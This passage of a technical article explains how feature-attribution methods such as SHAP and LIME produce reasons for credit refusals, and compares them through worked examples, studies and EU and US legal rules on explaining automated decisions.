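A boosted-tree model does not give points for each factor, so a lender using one cannot follow either method literally. The commentary also accepts any method that gives "substantially similar" results, but it is unclear what this means without points to compare. Shapley values are a natural extension of the official methods. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, describe a similar approach, in which the lender works out how much each feature contributes to the gap in predicted default risk between the refused applicant and a group of approved borrowers.

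The reasons a lender gives may relate only to factors it actually scored. This rule favours marginal contributions, because conditional contributions could lead the lender to name a factor that its model ignores.

The CFPB (2022) announced that companies must give specific and accurate reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms, and set out this guidance in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Blattner and Spiess note that the circular reminded lenders to "validate the accuracy" of explanation methods that only approximate the model, a description that fits LIME. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act, Regulation B or the commentary, so lenders with complex models must still give applicants accurate reasons.

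### A test on 3,000 refused applicants

Blattner and Spiess, working with the non-profit research centre FinRegLab, tested whether explanation tools can find the right factors for these notices. They used US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. Their simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 features, while the complex ones used hundreds. They counted applicants as refused if the predicted risk of default was above 10%, and sampled 3,000 refused credit card applicants. For each applicant, every tool had to pick out four features as drivers of the refusal, because notices usually give up to four reasons. Some tools came from companies that sell them to lenders, and the researchers set up others from open-source software.

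They checked the named features in two ways:

- Neighbours: they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for the four features. If the model would accept that person, something other than the four features must have mattered.
- Changes: they altered the four features, mostly in the applicant's favour, and recorded how the prediction moved.

The table gives the average results for the complex models.

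| How the four features were chosen | Neighbours accepted | Change in predicted default risk | Applicants accepted after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

SHAP did well on the first test, while LIME was only slightly better than choosing features at random. Part of the gap may come from how the tools ranked the features. In this test, a positive SHAP value means that the feature raised the predicted risk. Some SHAP tools used these positive values, but two others ranked features by absolute size, so they could give a feature that counted strongly in the applicant's favour as a reason for the refusal. For those two tools, about 19% of neighbours were accepted, going by the published averages. At least two of the three LIME tools also ranked by absolute size, but this cannot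 explain the whole gap, because even the best LIME tool had 20% of neighbours accepted, compared with 6% for the worst of the SHAP tools that used positive values.

The neighbour test is also fairly lenient. Someone who shares four bad entries in a credit file probably shares others, so the model may refuse that person for reasons the tool did not identify. The second test is stricter because it changes only the identified features. SHAP passed it too, in that its features moved the prediction more than random features did, and more than the features most closely correlated with them. LIME's features moved the prediction more than the correlated ones for just over half of the models.

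But 13% is low for anyone who hopes to use the reasons to get a loan. Even with the best tool, changing all four features got only 15% of the refused applicants accepted. The likely explanations, according to Blattner and Spiess, are that a model with hundreds of features gives little weight to any one of them and that some applicants were far above the 10% limit to begin with.

They also asked companies for a feasible path to acceptance within 12 months. The companies knew which features could change in that time and by how much they usually change. For complex models, the proposed changes often had to be very numerous or impractically large to reverse the refusal. Changing broader groups of related features together was more promising.

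Grouping related features also helps the lender choose which reasons to give. A complex model may have separate features for mortgage payments that are 30, 60 and 90 days late. If each adds 2 points to the predicted risk and the level of debt adds 5, debt ranks first, even though the three late-payment features together add 6. Because contributions add up, the lender can sum them within a group before ranking. Good tools often identified different individual features for the same applicant, but most of these differences disappeared once Blattner and Spiess took feature families and correlations into account.

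The test did not cover the notices that applicants read. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide some feature descriptions from the companies, so the companies could not translate those features into reasons such as "insufficient income". Because nobody knew the true reasons for each refusal, the researchers could tell which tools did better but not how often a tool was right. The models were also less refined than the ones lenders use.

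### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

In the leading European case, an Austrian operator refused a customer, known as CK, a mobile phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, a right under Article 15 of the GDPR. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more, and lost in 2019. It had told her little beyond a score, which indicated very good credit standing despite the refusal, and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

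CK then tried to have the 2019 decision enforced, and the administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert asked for the data, the mathematical formula, the value given to CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

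In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person may demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the person understand which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company cannot avoid the duty by saying that its system is complicated. The Court's unofficial press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes a slightly broader duty, under which people must also be able to understand how the system used their data.

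The judgment says, as one example, that the Vienna court could find it transparent enough to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different credit profile result. Counterfactual information, or a ceteris paribus curve that crosses the pass mark, fits this description better than contributions do. For the applicant with 100 points, the agency could say that a payment history worth 65 points and a level of debt worth 43 would have brought the total to 140, and explain what sort of record earns those points. The contributions of −35, −22 and −13 do not include the pass mark. For a non-additive model, the impossibility theorem means that they may not even show whether a change would help.

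The example is only one possibility, so it does not rule out contributions. The Vienna court had also asked whether the agency must disclose how much each input influenced the rating. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered with its general standard and neither required nor excluded this disclosure. Contributions could form part of an explanation, but a list of the largest ones might not show which data the system used, because a feature that the model relies on can have a contribution of zero.

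The judges ruled that a company cannot decide for itself what to withhold as a trade secret. It must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The judges interpreted the law and left CK's own dispute to the Vienna court.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

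The GDPR right is strongest for decisions that a machine makes alone. The AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using a system's output, such as when a loan officer uses a credit score. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the person affected can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

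Article 86 does not specify a type of explanation. A few feature contributions might convey the main elements of a credit score, but they would not explain how the loan officer used it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This is close to the purpose the judges gave for the GDPR right.

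Article 86 seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, when the AI Act became generally applicable. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter and is not among the postponed provisions. However, the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

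Under the amended Act, the rules cover operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly after that date. A bank that keeps its existing scoring system unchanged might therefore owe a refused applicant no explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR right would still apply to fully automated refusals. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

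## What the methods share and where they disagree

Different methods can give a lender different reasons for the same refusal, even if each method works as designed. For "x1 or x2" with both features at 1, the contributions in earlier sections ranged from 0 to 1/2 per feature. These differences come from a few choices.

### Three choices behind each method

Every contribution method hides some features and measures how the model's output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, described 26 explanation methods by three choices:

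1. How the method removes features. It may replace them with a default such as grey pixels, draw values from reference data, or retrain the model without them.
2. Which output it observes. This may be one prediction, the error of that prediction, or the error over a whole data set.
3. How it summarises the results for all the different coalitions.

The second choice matters most when a prediction is wrong. Suppose the "or" model predicts 1 at (1, 1) but the true outcome is 0. If all four combinations are equally likely, each feature contributes +1/8 to the prediction. The squared error rises from 9/16 for the average prediction of 3/4 to 1 for the model's prediction, so each feature contributes half the increase, 7/32, to the error.

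The five methods in the next table all analyze the model's prediction. Covert and colleagues classified LIME, KernelSHAP and the early versions of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method. They did not list the 2008 method, the 2014 method or breakDown, but these can be classified from their formulas. The results assume that all four combinations are equally common and that LIME uses its default kernel width.

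| Method | Replacement for absent features | Summary | x1 and x2 at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 method | random values of the feature | effect of removing one feature from the full set | 0 and 0 |
| 2014 method | values from reference instances | average effect over all orders | 1/8 and 1/8 |
| KernelSHAP | values from reference instances | regression with Shapley weights | 1/8 and 1/8 |
| breakDown | values from reference instances | effects in one order | 1/4 and 0 |
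| LIME | values from other bins | regression with weights that fall with distance | 0.39 and 0.39 |

The 2014 method and KernelSHAP differ only in how they estimate the same numbers. LIME's coefficients are larger mainly because it removes a feature by replacing a 1 with a 0. Removing both features therefore always gives (0, 0), while the other methods draw a replacement value that is often 1 again.

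Covert and colleagues object that LIME for tables does not fully remove a feature, because the replacement depends on the value it replaces. In the "or" model, removing both features from (1, 1) gives a prediction of 0, but removing both from (0, 0) gives 1. If the features were fully removed, the two predictions would be the same.

LIME's regression is flexible enough to reproduce most of the other summaries. Without a penalty on the coefficients, the result depends on which coalitions get weight:

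- Weight only on the full set and the sets with one feature missing gives the effect of removing each feature, as in the 2008 method.
- Weight only on the empty set and the single features gives the effect of each feature alone.
- Equal weight on every coalition gives the Banzhaf value, a measure from the study of voting power. It averages a feature's effect over all coalitions instead of all orders.
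- The weights in KernelSHAP give the Shapley value.

With two features, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are equal. With three, they can differ, as they do for the model "x1 or x2 or x3" at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0, 0). Adding x1 changes the prediction only for the empty coalition, one of the four coalitions of the other features, so the Banzhaf value of x1 is 1/4. The three Banzhaf values sum to 3/4, although the prediction rises by 1. The Shapley values are 1/3 each and sum to 1.

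Covert and colleagues also argue for using the conditional value function to remove correlated features. A classifier estimates the probability of a class given all the features, so they want a coalition's value to be the probability of the class given only the features in the coalition. They prove that only the conditional value function does this while obeying the laws of probability for the actual data. The argument is good only for people who want coalition values to be such probabilities.

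### How the methods assign interactions

The third choice is easier to understand after splitting the model itself into parts. A functional decomposition writes the model as

f(x) = f_∅ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

where f_∅ is the average prediction, each fᵢ is the main effect of one feature, and the later terms are interactions among two or more. At a single instance, these are the same interactions that Štrumbelj and Kononenko used to derive their contributions. For "x1 or x2" with all four combinations equally likely, the parts are as follows.

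| x1, x2 | Average | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Interaction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |

Statisticians call this functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). If the features are independent, the variances of the parts add up to the variance of the predictions. Here each of the three parts has a variance of 1/16, so the interaction accounts for a third of the total.

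*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses this decomposition to compare methods by how much of each interaction they assign to a feature. One example is the model x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, where the features are independent and average 0. At (1, 1, 1) the model predicts 5, and its average prediction is 0. The table adds breakDown's rule, with the features taken in the order x1, x2, x3.

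| Rule | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average over all orders (Shapley value) | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 5 |
| One order (breakDown) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Removing one feature (2008 method) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

The first rule ignores interactions. The Shapley value splits each one equally among the features involved, and breakDown gives all of it to the last feature to join. The 2008 method gives each of the features involved the full interaction, so it counts the interaction between x1 and x2 twice and the three-way interaction three times. In the "or" model, it gives each feature its main effect of 1/4 plus the whole interaction of −1/4, for a total of 0.

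If a model has no interactions, all four rules give each feature its main effect, so methods that use the same reference agree. Their results can differ more as the interactions grow. Methods that use different references can disagree even on an additive model. For the model x1 + x2 at (1, 1), where each feature is equally often 0 and 1, Shapley values are 1/2 each because they compare 1 with the average. LIME's coefficients are 1 each because it compares 1 with 0.

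The methods also disagree when the value function is conditional and the features are correlated. In the copied-feature example, the model is f = x1 and x2 always equals x1. At (1, 1), learning either value or both raises the expected prediction by 1/2. The conditional decomposition therefore has two main effects of 1/2 and an interaction of −1/2, although the model contains no interaction. Each feature's contribution is 1/2 when measured alone, 1/4 under the Shapley value, and 0 when measured by removing that feature from the full set.

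An analyst can use the first and last rules as a quick check before computing Shapley values, since each needs the values of only two coalitions per feature. A large gap between the two results means that the feature takes part in interactions, but a small gap does not rule them out, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

### Reporting interactions separately

An analyst can report interactions separately, as iBreakDown does, instead of choosing a rule for dividing them among the features. Shapley interaction values also give each pair of features its own number. For "x1 or x2" at (1, 1), the pair's value of −1/4 shows that the features are redundant, which the ordinary Shapley values of 1/8 for each feature do not show.

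Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extended the idea to groups of up to n features. With n = 1 their method gives ordinary Shapley values, and with n equal to the number of features it gives the full decomposition. They prove that if no interaction in the model involves more than n features, the method recovers every part of the model exactly. With ten features, however, the explanation grows from 55 numbers at n = 2 to 1,023 at n = 10.

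Their result also explains why SHAP plots often show quite different contributions for age among people of the same age. The contributions differ because the Shapley value includes interactions in the contributions of single features. In the "or" model, x1 = 1 contributes 1/8 or 3/8 depending on x2, but its main effect is always 1/4.

Fumagalli and colleagues give an example from a language model that scores film reviews from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The model gave "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" a score of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the baseline. The word "but" had a negative effect alone but a positive Shapley value, because the pairwise values included strong positive interactions between "but" and both "bad" and "enjoyable". A reader who saw only the Shapley value might think that the model treats "but" as a positive word.

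Interaction values still depend on the reference. The "or" model is x1 + x2 − x1·x2, so with the single point (0, 0) as the reference, the main effects at (1, 1) are 1 each and the interaction is −1.

### Other ways of sorting the methods

Molnar's *Methods Overview* sorts methods by what they require and what they explain. This helps a reader find a method for a given model, but the overview lists LIME and Shapley values together as local attribution methods without showing why their numbers differ. The removal framework shows why they differ. It also connects local and global methods. Permutation feature importance removes one feature at a time, as the 2008 method does, but measures the error over a data set. The framework does not cover counterfactual explanations or purely gradient-based methods. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) sorts removal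 methods by three similar choices, the first of which is a functional decomposition.

Fumagalli and colleagues classify methods mainly by how far the explanation accounts for the distribution of the data and how much of the interactions between features it includes. This makes their classification the most useful one for predicting when two methods will disagree, but LIME's distance weights mean that it fits the classification only partly.

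Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, arrange Shapley methods by value function, from local to global. Local methods compare an instance with one reference point, and global methods divide up the variance of all predictions. The contributions in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's papers explain one instance by comparing it with a whole population, so they fall in between, and Borgonovo and colleagues call them "glocal". Molnar calls them local in his map, which readers could take to mean that they describe how the model behaves near the instance.

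Vidal and Ferry (2026) sort the field differently again in their survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. They separate transparency, where people can inspect the model directly, from explainability, where an algorithm produces explanations, often after training. They then list explanations by form: attribution scores, counterfactuals, examples and surrogate models. LIME fits two of these forms, since its attribution scores come from a surrogate. They focus mainly on which tasks an optimisation program can solve with a guarantee, such as finding a provably smallest explanation. They class local explanation methods as heuristics, whereas Molnar's map does not distinguish heuristics from methods with guarantees.

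### The disagreement problem

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at the top features, their order and the signs of their contributions.

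Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these habits. Suppose one explanation's features, in order of rank, are debt (+5), income (−3) and age (+2), and another's are income (−4), debt (+3) and savings (+1).

| Measure | What it counts among the top three | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | shared features | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | shared features in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | shared features with the same sign | 2/3 |
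| Signed rank agreement | shared features with the same position and sign | 0 |

The other two measures compare the order of user-selected features in two explanations, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both.

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on criminal records, German credit applications, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in multiple cases. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much more closely on patches of photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

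Disagreement tended to increase with the number of features and was similar or greater for neural networks compared with logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models make it harder for each method to find the true explanation. Methods can also disagree because they measure different things, as gradients and contributions do even for a linear model.

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When they thought the two disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, often because of its theory or because it was common for tabular data. About a third of the reasons they gave were that an explanation matched their intuition, which is a poor test if the aim is to find unexpected behavior in the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% resolved disagreements arbitrarily or did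 not know how to, comes from only 14 people. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods' explanations of them disagree less. This spares users a confusing choice between explanations, but two methods can agree without answering the question the user needs answered.

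### When SHAP disagrees with itself

More recent work finds large differences between runs of a single method. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of Alice, a loan applicant whom a model rejects with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the most important features. A second run on the same model and application ranks her savings, checking account and credit history highest.

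They tested five kinds of model on four data sets. Each run used 100 reference instances, the number in many of the shap package's tutorials. For each person, they compared the top three features across pairs of runs. They counted a difference as large if it exceeded a threshold from simulations that partly scrambled a ranking at random. The table shows the share of comparisons with a large difference for a transformer, a type of neural network, when the reference instances were drawn at random.

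| Data set | Instances | Features | Large differences in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| German credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

Almost none of the differences were large when measured by contribution size. Two features with contributions of 0.050 and 0.048 can swap places after a tiny change. But near-ties at the bottom of the top three do not account for all the changes in ranking, since the first-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons on Give Me Some Credit. First place was far more stable on the German credit and diabetes data, where the feature that usually ranked first did so in about 96–97% of runs.

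Some of the variation would remain even if each run computed Shapley values exactly, because each set of reference instances defines a slightly different value function. For "x1 or x2" at (1, 1), each contribution is half the share of (0, 0) among the reference instances. In a random sample of 100, that share is usually between 17% and 33%, so each contribution is usually between about 0.08 and 0.17.

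Retraining the model with a new random seed also changed the explanations. Retraining generally changed them more than rerunning SHAP did on the two smaller data sets, while rerunning SHAP changed them more on the two larger ones. A retrained model is a different model, so its explanation may differ and still be correct. The analyst can reduce variation between SHAP runs on the same model.

Replacing the reference data with a few cluster centres made the explanations much more consistent across runs, but also moved them away from those based on the full data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed greatly from those found using all the training data in 89% of these explanations, compared with 6% for random samples. High confidence in the prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation.

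Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting results over several runs instead of a single list. Using more reference instances would also help and may be practical for individual decisions. Their slowest reported example took about 24 hours for 9,000 people, or roughly ten seconds each. A lender explaining one refusal could use ten times as many reference instances, which would cut the variation from random sampling to about a third.

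### Benchmarks with known answers

A benchmark that included the correct contributions could settle some disagreements. Researchers build artificial models for this purpose because, as Krishna and colleagues note, the correct contributions are usually unknown for real black boxes. The simplest test checks whether an explanation finds the features that a model uses, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they tested LIME with reviews. This test does not check how much credit each feature gets.

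Checking the amounts requires a definition of the correct amount. Fumagalli and colleagues consider the model 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, which does not depend on a fourth feature, x4. All four features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and every feature equals 1 in the instance being explained. If the features are independent, x4 gets 0 under any of the definitions. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, x4's marginal contribution is still 0, but learning x4 alone raises the expected prediction by about 6.4, compared with 6.5 for x1. Even though the model's formula is fully known, the correct amount for x4 could be 0 or nearly the largest of the four, depending on the definition.

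The tests by Aas and colleagues and by Janzing and colleagues had the same problem, and retraining does not avoid it. One well-known test, Remove and Retrain, deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy drops. In the copied-feature example, an explanation of f = x1 that ranks x1 first is right about the model, but deleting x1 does not reduce accuracy because the new model can use x2 instead.

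Benchmarks of estimators are more reliable, because each feature has exactly one correct contribution once researchers fix the value function, the reference data and the Shapley formula. Researchers can then measure how close KernelSHAP or OddSHAP gets to that contribution. Some benchmarks, such as OpenXAI, also report stability, which requires no correct answer, but the results with cluster centres show that a stable explanation can be far from the intended one.
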